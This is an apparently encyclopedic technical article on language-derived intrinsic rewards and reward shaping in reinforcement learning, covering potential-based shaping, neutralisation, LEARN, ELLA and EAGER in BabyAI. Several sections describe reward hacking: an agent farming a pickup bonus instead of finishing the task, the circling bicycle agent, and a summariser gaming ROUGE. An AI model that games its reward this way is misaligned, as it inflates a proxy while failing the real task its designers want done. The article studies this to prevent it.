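# Intrinsic rewards derived from language goals in reinforcement learning

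## Background: sparse task rewards and extra rewards computed from an instruction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In language-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives an instruction in words, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box", and its reward depends on carrying out that instruction. Usually the agent receives the reward only at the end, and only if it has completed the whole task, so on a long task it may go a very long time with nothing to learn from. Some methods address this by using hand-written rules, a trained classifier or a large language model to break the instruction into parts, then give the agent small extra rewards for progress on those parts. These rewards can greatly speed up learning, but they can also train the agent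 to do something other than the task. Researchers worked out the mathematics behind this problem before language models existed.

### Agents that follow instructions

At each time step the environment, real or simulated, is in some state s. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s', and the agent receives a reward r, which may be zero. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

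r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.89 now if it is twelve steps ahead and about 0.37 if it is a hundred steps ahead.

*EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the instruction in both the reward function and the policy. The reward function takes the goal as an argument along with the state and action, so the same action in the same state can earn 1 under one goal and 0 under another. The policy takes the words of the instruction as input along with the agent's current observation. A single policy then has to handle every instruction. The instruction that states the whole task is the language goal, and the reward for achieving it is the task reward.

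The ball and the box come from *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), a widely used test world built for research on agents that learn from instructions. The world is a flat grid, sometimes a single room of six by six cells and sometimes a maze of nine such rooms, containing balls, boxes, keys and doors in several colours. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it. A small grammar generates about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ different instructions, far too many to write a reward for each by hand, so a program called the verifier checks whether the agent's actions have fulfilled the current instruction.

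### Why the agent almost never finds the reward

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a text version of the same world. The agent has six primitive actions, including turning, moving forward and picking things up. If it completes the task after N steps, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × N/H, where H is the maximum number of steps. It receives zero at every other step. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse.

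Suppose the shortest solution takes twelve actions: five turns and moves to reach the ball, one action to pick it up, five more turns and moves to reach a spot beside the box, and one action to put the ball down. An untrained agent chooses among its six actions at random, so its chance of choosing those twelve in order is (1/6)¹², or about one in 2.2 billion.

That figure is too pessimistic, since many routes lead to the box and the agent has time to wander. A more generous guess is that, within the step limit, a random agent picks up the red ball in one episode out of 50 and, once it holds the ball, puts it down beside the blue box one time in 100. The agent would then complete the task in one episode out of 5,000. The other 4,999 would all return zero, leaving the training algorithm no basis for ranking them. If the agent also had to get through a locked door, which a random agent opens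 perhaps one time in 50, the odds would fall to one in 250,000. Even a success is hard to learn from, because the single reward at the end does not show which of the preceding actions mattered (the credit assignment problem).

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that the deep-learning methods of their time needed millions of reward queries or hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. Agents built on language models start out better than agents that act at random, but their task rewards are often sparse too. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate websites. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, often after many clicks, and 0 otherwise.

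The random agent would earn a reward for the pickup alone about 100 times in 5,000 episodes. Once the agent had learned to pick up the ball reliably, it would need only the one-in-100 event to earn the task reward.

### Rewards for novelty and rewards for the instruction

Intrinsic reward is reward that the agent or its training system computes in addition to the task reward. Much of the research on it concerns novelty. The agent earns a bonus for reaching states that it has rarely visited or that it failed to predict, and the bonus shrinks as those states become familiar. This encourages exploration, but Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that a large environment holds endless novelty unrelated to the task, such as a noisy television or the movement of leaves on a tree. In the grid world, an agent that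 earns reward for novelty may carry a green key into every corner of every room, and each new arrangement earns as much reward as a step towards the blue box.

An intrinsic reward derived from a language goal uses the instruction to decide which events to reward. For example, the agent might be rewarded for picking up the red ball but not for moving the green key. This selectivity comes from basing the reward on the task, not from using language alone. Some novelty methods describe states in words and reward new descriptions, but Du and colleagues object that such a method can still drive an agent to try every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. They also give a useful test for any intrinsic reward: it should be easier to optimise than the task reward, and well enough aligned with it that behaviour which maximises the intrinsic reward also maximises the task reward.

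### What such a system has to supply

To reward an agent for completing parts of an instruction, a designer needs a source of subgoals. A subgoal is an intermediate objective that seems likely to help with the language goal; it need not be strictly necessary or come in a fixed order. In the running example, "pick up the red ball" is an obvious subgoal. Other subgoals are not stated in the instruction. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues deliberately let instructions omit such details. In one of their examples, the agent must unlock a green door with a green key that is not mentioned in the instruction, so a method that uses only the instruction's words will miss the subgoal of getting the key.

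The system also needs a completion detector, which decides whether the agent has met a subgoal. In a grid world, a few lines of code can check this from the simulator's state. For a web page or a camera image, the detector is normally a trained model, which sometimes makes mistakes. Each subgoal also needs a reward size. A bonus of 0.001 for the ball will hardly affect what the agent learns, while a bonus of 5 makes the ball worth more than the task.

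The remaining part is a safeguard that keeps the extra rewards from changing which behaviour is best. Wang and colleagues list among their field's open problems how to add intermediate rewards without hindering completion of the final goal.

Carta and colleagues observe that earlier methods needed task-specific engineering to choose the subgoals, test whether they were completed, or set the size of the reward. Their system generates subgoals automatically by masking words in the instruction and having a model predict them from the agent's behaviour.

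### How a bonus spoils the task

Suppose a designer keeps the BabyAI task reward, with a limit of 100 steps, and adds a reward of 0.1 each time the agent picks up the red ball. An agent that takes the twelve actions without detours receives 0.1 for the pickup and 1 − 0.9 × 12/100 = 0.892 for the task, an undiscounted total of 0.992.

Another agent picks up the ball on step 6, drops it, picks it up again on step 8, and repeats this until time runs out. It makes 48 pickups and earns a reward of 4.8. It could instead deliver the ball on step 100, but by then the task reward has shrunk to 0.1, and it would miss three pickups worth 0.3 in total. So the best policy under the designer's reward never puts the ball next to the box.

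Researchers encountered this problem before they had a theory of it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress on the way, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the general reason, which is that an agent can collect more reward by returning to a region many times if the designer rewards entering it and does not penalise leaving it.

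This kind of failure is called reward hacking. The subgoal reward is a proxy, a measurable signal that the designer uses in place of the real goal. Reward hacking means increasing the proxy without improving performance on the real task, or while harming it. The agent with the ball found the best policy for the reward it was given, so its learning was not at fault.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding intermediate rewards to the task reward in order to speed up learning is called reward shaping. The agent trains on the sum, but the designer still judges it by the task reward alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. They attach to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward r for moving from s to s' with

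r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent thus gains the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and loses the potential of the state it leaves. For any function Φ, the new reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the old one, provided that the episode ends in the right way (a condition that becomes important below). This property is called policy invariance. As a converse, Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

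Now let Φ be the fraction of subgoals done. If the two subgoals are holding the red ball and having it next to the box, Φ is 0 while the agent's hands are empty and ½ while it holds the ball. With γ = 0.9, picking up the ball gives a reward of 0.9 × ½ − 0 = 0.45. Dropping it again gives 0.9 × 0 − ½ = −0.5, which is discounted to 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 because it comes one step later. These rewards cancel, however many times the agent repeats the cycle.

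If the loop starts with the ball in hand, dropping it and picking it up again gives a total shaping reward of −0.095. The agent loses the same amount by standing still for two steps while holding the ball, so the loop gains it nothing here either. Bahrpeyma warns that this is often misread. A single step inside a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, as the pickup does, and the gains and losses cancel only over the whole loop.

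They cancel because the sum telescopes. Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, every intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. For example, Φ(s₁) enters with +γ when the agent arrives in s₁ and with −γ when it leaves. The sum is therefore γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot change the starting state, so Φ(s₀) shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. If the task never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

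### The end of the episode

Most training uses episodes that end, and in these the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. It depends on the final state, and therefore on the agent's actions. Grześ illustrates the problem with two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Leaving out the potential of the previous state, which is the same for both, entering the first gives a reward of 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ. For any γ above 10/99, the agent prefers the second state, even though its task reward is 0.

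The same thing can happen with the ball. Suppose the agent is holding it, and the only remaining way to get it to the box succeeds one time in five and otherwise loses the ball for good. With a task reward of 1 and no discounting, trying is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0, so the agent should try. If the final potential stays in the sum, at 1 for a finished task and ½ for an episode that ends with the ball in hand, then trying is worth 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.5, so the agent holds the ball until time runs out.

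Grześ's remedy is to set Φ to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in an episode that passes through it and continues. In a successful episode, again without discounting, the agent receives ½ at the pickup and 1 − ½ on the last step, which is the task reward minus the potential it gives up. The total is 1, the same as the task reward alone. If time runs out while the agent holds the ball, the last step adds −½ and the total is 0. Several later systems use a related correction called neutralisation, which subtracts all earlier bonuses at the end of a successful episode.

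Paying the bonus for the ball only once per episode stops the loop, but it can still favour an episode that collects many subgoals over one that finishes the task. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) helps to explain why. It extends the invariance result to potentials that depend on the whole history of states, so Φ may count every subgoal the agent has met, including those it has since undone. Without discounting, a once-only bonus is exactly the shaping reward for such a potential, with the final correction left out. The bonuses therefore stay in the episode's total reward, which can matter when they depend on how the episode ends, as with the agent above that keeps hold of the ball instead of risking it.

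*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this correction, which sets the final potential to zero, gives every episode that misses the goal the same return when only the goal carries a task reward. An agent that carried the ball to within one cell of the box gets the same return as one that spun on the spot. The rewards at individual steps still carry information, but an algorithm that compares only whole-episode returns cannot use it. The paper therefore leaves final potentials in place, accepting a weaker guarantee in return for faster learning. Wang and colleagues also give up strict invariance, arguing that nobody knows the true potentials in complex environments and that a useful training signal matters more.

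### Learning speed and task success

Under policy invariance, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can still affect how soon the agent finds it. Bahrpeyma summarises a 2003 result by Wiewiora about simple learners that keep a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. Training such a learner with a potential Φ amounts to training it without shaping, but with Φ(s) as the first estimate for every action in state s. If the potential is the fraction of subgoals done, and that fraction is a fair guide to how close the agent is to success, these first estimates help the agent learn sooner. If a faulty detector supplies the fraction, the agent may spend a long time exploring in the wrong place, though the best policy stays the same. A fixed bonus with the same faulty detector is worse, because the error becomes part of what the agent is maximising. The equivalence does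 not carry over automatically to the large neural networks in current systems.

For any system that rewards subgoals, one therefore has to ask whether the extra reward speeds up learning and whether it still tracks task success once the agent is optimising it. To answer the first question, one trains the agent with and without the extra reward and compares how many steps each version needs to reach a given rate of task success. To answer the second, one records both the extra reward and the success rate throughout training. Early on they may well rise together, because an agent that never touches the ball cannot deliver it. Later, the bonus of the agent with the fixed bonus climbs from 0.1 to 4.8 per episode while its success rate falls to zero, so a plot of the reward alone would wrongly suggest steady improvement.

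Potential-based shaping also preserves the optimal policy only under the task reward as the designer has specified it. In BabyAI, a verifier with full access to the grid computes that reward. Wang and colleagues use a judge model, a language model that determines from the record of the agent's actions and the final page whether the goal has been met. If the judge accepts a failed task as a success, shaping will still preserve the policy that the judge scores highest.

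## Rewarding simpler instructions that serve a harder one: ELLA

An early way to get intermediate rewards from language was to check whether the agent's behaviour resembled what the instruction described. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. Their system, LEARN, measures behaviour only by the agent's actions. At each step, it computes the fraction of steps so far in which the agent took each of the game's 18 actions. A neural network then estimates the probability that this mix of actions fits the instruction and the probability that it does not. The first minus the second is the potential in a potential-based shaping reward.

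Goyal and colleagues trained the network on 6,870 descriptions that online workers wrote for three-second clips of people playing the game. For the instruction "climb down the ladder", the network's output correlated at 0.07 with the share of "down" moves and between −0.55 and −0.61 with the shares of the other seven common actions. The reward therefore worked mostly by discouraging irrelevant moves.

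Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks, each with a task reward of 1 for reaching a fixed position. Over 500,000 training steps, agents with the language reward completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 for agents with the task reward alone. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one. The descriptions of that task included "Jump once then down", and the network's rewards matched them poorly. The researchers suspect that "jump" was hard to learn because people use it for three separate actions in the game (jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right).

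They also proved a version of policy invariance by adding counts of past actions to the state, so that the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a later paper on adding intrinsic rewards safely, lists LEARN among the methods that preserve the best policy. However, the proof for LEARN does not deal with the potential left over when an episode ends, the problem Grześ described.

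A mix of actions carries no information about their order or the objects involved. In BabyAI, picking up a yellow key and picking up a blue one take the same action, so LEARN's potential cannot distinguish them. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) extended LEARN in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and report that their version completed tasks more often than LEARN on average across 15 tasks in the same game. For instructions with several steps, Goyal and colleagues suggested that a separate module could predict when the agent has finished each step. ELLA uses such a module.

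### Learning that the yellow door needs the yellow key

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) rewards an agent for completing simple instructions that help with a harder one. Suppose the language goal is "open the yellow door". The door is locked, and the agent must be holding the yellow key to open it, but the instruction does not mention a key. The designer supplies low-level instructions of one type, such as "pick up the yellow key", "pick up the blue box" and "pick up the grey ball", without saying which of them help open the yellow door. ELLA learns this during training, using two classifiers.

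The first is the termination classifier, which is ELLA's completion detector. It takes a state and a low-level instruction and outputs 1 if the agent has just completed that instruction, and 0 otherwise. Mirchandani and colleagues train it before reinforcement learning starts, on states labelled by whether the agent has completed the instruction. They can then run it on every step of an episode, once for each low-level instruction, to record every instruction the agent completed.

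The second is the relevance classifier, which takes the language goal and a low-level instruction and predicts whether the instruction helps with the goal. There are no labels for this, so ELLA collects its own from successful episodes. Suppose the agent opens the yellow door for the first time, and the termination classifier detects that it picked up a grey ball, a blue box and the yellow key on the way. ELLA stores these three pickups as its first estimate of what "open the yellow door" requires. In the next success, the agent picks up a red ball, the blue box and the yellow key. ELLA keeps only the pickups that are in both lists, those of the blue box and the yellow key. If the agent succeeds a third time without picking up the blue box, only the key is left.

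The relevance classifier trains on these lists, with the stored instructions as positive examples and the other low-level instructions as negative ones. Because its input includes the text of both the high-level and the low-level instruction, it may apply what it learns about yellow doors and keys to red ones.

Taking the intersection also removes some of the termination classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly detects a pickup in one episode, the false entry disappears unless the mistake recurs in every later success. Missed detections are harder to correct. If the classifier overlooks the yellow key once while another instruction stays on the list, the yellow key instruction drops out and later intersections cannot restore it. ELLA starts a new list from the latest episode only when an intersection is empty.

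When the agent completes a low-level instruction that the relevance classifier accepts, it receives a bonus λ. It can earn the bonus only once per instruction in each episode. If it completes several instructions in the same step, it still receives only one λ.

ELLA learns from successes which low-level instructions are relevant, but the bonus is meant to produce those successes in the first place. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore initialise the relevance classifier to accept every low-level instruction. At first the agent earns a bonus for picking up anything. This is a fairly crude reward for exploration, but it leads the agent to hold the yellow key much more often than it would under random actions. The bonus becomes more selective once the agent has opened some doors.

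### Results in BabyAI

Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with LEARN and with no shaping. They trained each method three times on each of six tasks, always using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The "room" task takes place on a single 7 × 7 grid and the "maze" tasks in two such rooms joined by a door, with extra objects placed at random as distractions.

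| Task | Example of a language goal | Low-level instructions | Learning speed with ELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutNext-Room | put the purple ball next to the blue key | go to an object | faster |
| PutNext-Maze | put the purple ball next to the blue key | go to an object | faster, with a larger relative gain than in one room |
| Unlock-Maze | open the green door (locked) | pick up an object | faster |
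| Open&Pick-Maze | open the red door and pick up the blue box | open a door; go to an object | faster |
| Combo-Maze | put next, open or pick up | go to an object | about the same |
| Sequence-Maze | pick up a purple key, then move the grey box beside the red one | go to an object | slightly faster |

The results in the table fit the explanation that subgoals help when they are much easier to reach than the task. In Unlock-Maze, an agent without shaping rarely picks up the right key and uses it by chance, so it rarely receives the task reward. In Combo-Maze, many of the goals require little more than going to an object and taking one further action. An agent that has learned to go to the right object has nearly completed the task, so the bonus for getting there adds little.

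Carta and colleagues later reran ELLA's published code on a locked-door task. At the end of training, the average return was 0.8765 for ELLA and 0.8747 for PPO without shaping. An episode can return at most 1, so both agents must have been opening the door in at least 87% of episodes. Because their final returns were almost equal, any benefit from the bonus on this task must have been mainly faster learning.

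Mirchandani and colleagues also tracked the lists of relevant instructions during training, which gives some idea of whether the bonuses rewarded instructions that served the task. In PutNext-Maze, the lists became shorter and the relevance classifier became very accurate as the agent's returns rose, so the agent increasingly earned its bonuses for relevant instructions. In Sequence-Maze, the lists grew longer and the classifier was less accurate. That task has over 1.5 million possible instructions, against 300 to 1,500 for the others, so the agent seldom meets the same instruction twice and ELLA has few lists to intersect. The bonuses there encouraged the agent to complete low-level instructions in general and improved its performance on the task only marginally.

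### What a person still has to supply

ELLA relies heavily on the designer to choose a suitable type of low-level instruction. In Unlock-Maze, Mirchandani and colleagues chose "pick up", which let ELLA reward the missing step of taking the key. ELLA then only had to learn which key goes with which door. If they had chosen "go to", the agent could have earned a bonus for standing next to the key but not for taking it.

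The termination classifier needs labelled examples. Mirchandani and colleagues used 15,000 positive and negative pairs for each low-level task. They acknowledge that ELLA is less practical where such examples are hard to collect, though they consider this a weaker requirement than that of LEARN, which needs full demonstrations.

The designer also has to set λ, which is easier with some idea of how long a good solution takes. ELLA learns relevance only from successful episodes, so it needs a reliable signal of success at the language goal, which the verifier provides in BabyAI.

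### Cancelling the bonuses after a success

The once-per-episode limit stops loops, but an agent could still prefer a roundabout success with many bonuses to a direct one with few. ELLA prevents this by neutralisation, which subtracts all the episode's bonuses at the last step if the agent succeeds.

Suppose the episode ends in success at step N with a task reward r_N, and the agent earned a bonus λ at each step t in some set T. ELLA replaces the final reward with

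r'_N = r_N − Σ γ^(t−N) λ,

where the sum runs over all t in T. To see why this works, add up the discounted rewards for the whole episode. A bonus at step t contributes γᵗλ. The final reward contributes γᴺr'_N, which is

γᴺr_N − Σ γᴺ γ^(t−N) λ = γᴺr_N − Σ γᵗλ.

The last sum is exactly what the bonuses contributed, so the total is γᴺr_N, the same as with the task reward alone.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, and suppose the agent picks up the yellow key at step 4 and opens the door at step 10. The bonus for the pickup adds 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066 to the return. The deduction at step 10 is 0.9⁻⁶ × 0.1 ≈ 0.188, which is larger than the bonus because rewards count for less six steps later. It lowers the return by 0.9¹⁰ × 0.188 ≈ 0.066, which cancels the bonus.

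Two successful episodes of the same length therefore get the same return, whatever bonuses the agent earned along the way, and a shorter success gets more than a longer one. The agent still receives the bonus when it picks up the key, so the training algorithm has a reward to learn from before the episode ends. Carta and colleagues, who reuse neutralisation in EAGER, found that without it their agent learned faster but settled on a worse policy.

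ELLA applies the deduction only to successful episodes. An agent that picks up the yellow key but never reaches the door keeps its bonus. The extra reward is most useful in these failed episodes, because they would otherwise return zero.

### How large the bonus can be

Since failures keep their bonuses, λ must be small enough that failing never pays better than succeeding. Let H be the maximum number of steps in an episode and K the number of low-level instructions. The agent can earn at most one bonus for each instruction, and discounting can only reduce a bonus, so a failed episode returns at most λK. The least rewarding success comes on the very last step and returns γᴴr_H. Every failure therefore scores below every success if

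λ < γᴴr_H / K.

In PutNext-Room, H is 128 and K is 36. Mirchandani and colleagues multiply the usual BabyAI reward by 20, so a success on the last step earns 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 2. With γ = 0.99, that is worth about 0.55 at the start of the episode. Dividing by K gives a limit of about 0.015, the value they report.

A bonus (λ) of 0.015 had little effect on learning, so Mirchandani and colleagues relaxed the requirement. A failure still had to score below the best policy's successes, but it could score above slower ones. This allowed λ to be 0.05 if the best policy finishes within 100 steps, and 0.25 if it finishes within 40 steps. These larger bonuses sped up learning. Values of 3, 5 and 10, far above any of the limits, distracted the agent from the task and made training unstable.

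The main experiments use a bonus of 0.25 for the PutNext, Unlock and Combo tasks, and 0.5 for Open&Pick and Sequence. Under the looser limit, an agent that has used up nearly all its time can do slightly better by not finishing. For example, with the PutNext-Room numbers, an agent that earns bonuses of 0.25 at steps 10, 20 and 30 and then fails has a return of about 0.62. If it succeeds at step 128 instead, neutralisation removes the bonuses and its return is 0.55. This does not matter for a policy that always finishes within 40 steps, but it could matter in a layout where even a good policy needs much longer.

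### When success is uncertain

Mirchandani and colleagues say that their reward is policy invariant in states from which the agent can still solve the task. The proof in their appendix writes the environment's transitions as probabilities, but it assumes that each policy either solves the task or does not. Under that assumption, every policy that solves the task keeps its original return, so the ranking among these policies stays the same. The limit on λ keeps the score of every failing policy below that of the best one, so the best policies are the same as before.

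However, the argument does not cover the many policies that succeed only some of the time. A made-up example has two yellow keys. Policy A checks a nearby spot where one of the keys lies half the time. If the key is there, the agent opens the door. Otherwise, it runs out of time without a key. Policy B always gets the other key, which is far away, but reaches the door in time in only 45% of episodes. For simplicity, every success in this example returns 1 after neutralisation, and a failure with the key in hand returns 0.15.

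The expected returns are

A: 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.50

B: 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.15 ≈ 0.53.

Training on the shaped reward favours B, although A opens the door more often. Neutralisation works as intended, since every success returns exactly what it would without bonuses. The limit on λ also holds, because a failure earns 0.15 and a success earns 1. But the limit only ensures that one success earns more than one failure, while the agent maximises its average return over many episodes. B fails in more than half of its episodes, and the 0.15 from each failure raises its average.

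The proof's assumptions exclude this case, since A and B each sometimes solve the task and sometimes fail. The example therefore does not refute the theorem, but it shows that the theorem cannot be extended to uncertain outcomes without a further condition. Making the bonus smaller would not be enough in general. In the example, any failure bonus above 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, puts B ahead, and an even smaller bonus would do so if B's success rate were closer to A's. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly points out that one-time milestone bonuses can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

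This problem can also arise in BabyAI. The agent sees only part of the grid, and object positions change between episodes, so the same policy may succeed in one layout and run out of time in another.

The possible harm depends on how often the best policy fails. With a failure bonus of 0.15, a rival could beat policy A with a success rate as low as about 41%. If A succeeded 99% of the time, a rival would need a success rate above 98.8% to beat it, so the loss would be tiny. ELLA's reward should therefore be close to harmless at the end of training on tasks that agents eventually solve almost every time, but the risk is greater on tasks that even the best agent often fails.

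Taking the bonuses back after failures too would close the gap. At the last step of every episode, the method in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* subtracts all the intrinsic reward the agent has accumulated, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains. The proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged requires only that no intrinsic reward depends on the agent's future actions. In the example, A would then score 0.50 and B 0.45, which is the right order. Mirchandani and colleagues considered neutralising every episode but decided against it because all failures would then return zero in total, which they expected to slow the agent's learning.

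## Questions made from the instruction itself: EAGER

ELLA works only if a person knows the task well enough to choose which kind of instruction earns a bonus, such as "pick up" rather than "go to". EAGER, which Carta and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2022, takes its subgoals from the words of the instruction itself. A program blanks out one word of the instruction, and a trained model predicts the missing word using only what the agent has seen and done so far. If the prediction is correct, the agent earns a bonus, because its behaviour presumably relates to that part of the instruction.

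### From an instruction to a bonus

The program that writes the questions involves no learning. It masks each noun and each adjective in turn, so "put the red ball next to the blue box" gives four questions:

1. Put the ___ ball next to the blue box. (red)
2. Put the red ___ next to the blue box. (ball)
3. Put the red ball next to the ___ box. (blue)
4. Put the red ball next to the blue ___. (box)

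The question-answering model is EAGER's completion detector. After every action, it takes each open question and all the observations and actions of the episode so far, and outputs a probability for each possible answer. The answers are the words that the program can mask, plus "no_answer" for episodes that do not contain the missing word.

EAGER compares the most probable answer with the masked word. If they match, the agent's reward at that step becomes

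r'_t = r_t + λ × p(correct word | question, episode up to step t),

with one such bonus for each question that the model gets right at that step. EAGER then removes the question from the list. Otherwise the model could give the same correct answer on every later step, and the agent would earn the bonus each time. After a wrong answer or "no_answer", the agent earns nothing and the question stays open.

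Carta and colleagues scale the bonus by the model's confidence to favour simple behaviour. They expect the model to give the right word a lower probability after a long, confused episode than after a direct one, because the long episode is harder to interpret. The formula does not guarantee this result, which depends on what the model has learned from its training data.

### One episode with the red ball

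Suppose the agent takes the twelve actions described earlier, picking up the ball on step 6 and putting it down on step 12. For this kind of task in a single room, Carta and colleagues set λ to 2.4, limit the agent to 128 steps, and multiply the task reward by 20. The model's answers in the table are made up.

| Step | What the agent does | Correct answers, with probability | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
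| 1–5 | walks to the ball | none ("no_answer" to all four questions) | 0 |
| 6 | picks up the ball | "ball" (0.60) | 1.44 |
| 8 | carries it towards the box | "red" (0.50), after the wrong answer "green" on steps 6 and 7 | 1.20 |
| 11 | reaches a spot beside the box | "box" (0.70) | 1.68 |
| 12 | puts the ball down | "blue" (0.90) | 2.16 |

The task reward on step 12 is 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 12/128), or about 18.31. Like ELLA, EAGER neutralises the bonuses after a success, so it also subtracts 6.64 on that step, the total of the four bonuses after adjusting for discounting. The bonus for "blue" has no effect, because the agent gains and loses it on the same step. In a successful episode, only answers before the final step can guide the agent.

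If the agent drops the ball after step 8 and runs out of time, it keeps the first two bonuses, which total 2.46 after discounting by a factor of 0.99 per step. That is more than it would get for completing the task on step 97 or later.

The limit on λ derived for ELLA applies here too, with the number of questions in place of the number of low-level instructions. The strict version would keep λ below 0.14. Carta and colleagues used the looser version, assuming that a trained agent finishes within 40 steps, and got 2.4. Mirchandani and colleagues used 0.25 on a similar task under the same assumption. The bonus in EAGER can be about nine times larger because the total is divided among 4 questions, compared with 36 low-level instructions in ELLA.

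EAGER therefore has the same weakness as ELLA when success is uncertain. The failed episode above has about 15% of the return of the twelve-step success. The share was the same in the example with the two yellow keys, where the shaped reward favoured the policy that opened the door less often.

### Where the questions come from

The idea comes from research on evaluating automatic summaries. ROUGE, the usual metric, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) doesn't require a human-written summary. It generates questions from the source document and has a model answer them from the summary alone. The more questions the model can answer, the more of the document's information the summary has kept. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to texts that describe structured data.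 EAGER replaces the document with the instruction and the summary with the episode.

This part of the QuestEval score is a weighted average of answerability:

recall = Σ W(q) × (1 − p(unanswerable | summary, q)) / Σ W(q),

where W(q) is a learned estimate of how important question q is. The formula gives credit for any answer, including a wrong one. EAGER pays only for the right word, and in this it is closer to a forerunner on which Sylvain Lamprier, one of its own authors, also worked. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, mask names in a text and average the probabilities that a model gives to the correct ones after reading the summary.

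QuestEval also generates questions from the summary and answers them from the document, to catch invented facts. Scialom and colleagues compared the scores with ratings by human experts. On factual consistency, the correlation was 0.465 using only questions from the summary and 0.305 using only questions from the document.

EAGER has no reverse questions, so no question covers actions the instruction does not call for, such as carrying a green key around the room before fetching the ball. The detour takes the agent extra time and may lower the model's confidence.

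The 2019 work also tried question scores as a reward for training a summariser, alongside ROUGE. Training on ROUGE alone led to reward hacking: one version of the ROUGE score rose from 37.4 to 41.6, while human ratings of readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10. Scialom and colleagues also trained on a mixture of ROUGE and two question-based scores, with weights fitted to human ratings. Readability stayed about the same, at 6.96, and relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21. However, half of the training objective in that run came from imitating human summaries, which itself helps to keep text readable. The experiment suggests that question scores are a better proxy than word overlap, but it did not test them as the whole training objective.

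### Teaching the model when not to answer

BabyAI comes with a bot that can solve its tasks. Carta and colleagues used the bot to generate 7,500 successful episodes for each of four tasks: opening a door, picking up an object, putting one object next to another, and carrying out two such tasks in sequence. Nobody has to mark the subgoals in these episodes. The program makes questions by masking words in each episode's instruction, and the model learns to predict those words from the whole episode.

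A model trained only on these pairs would learn to always fill in a word. If the only ball in the room is red, it could answer "red" before the agent has moved. Carta and colleagues therefore pair some episodes with questions from other goals and train the model to output "no_answer" for them. In one example, the agent has put a red box next to a blue ball, and the question is "take the red ___ next to the blue key". The correct output is "no_answer", even though the agent handled a red box, because the episode involves a blue ball instead of a blue key. QuestEval's answering model is trained similarly, on questions paired with the wrong paragraphs.

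Such mismatches are harder to spot when the two goals share many words, so the training set favours pairs with more words in common. Carta and colleagues keep a mismatched question with a probability of about 10% if the goals share no words and about 42% if they share four, according to the formula in the paper's appendix.

The example also shows that a question in EAGER differs slightly from a subgoal. The model learns to fill the blank only when the rest of the sentence fits the episode. An agent that has just picked up the red ball has not yet put it next to anything, so, judged by the training examples, the right output for all four questions is still "no_answer". But if the model always followed that standard, every answer in a successful episode would come on the last step, where neutralisation cancels it. EAGER therefore depends on the model answering questions from unfinished episodes,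 although the model is trained only on complete ones.

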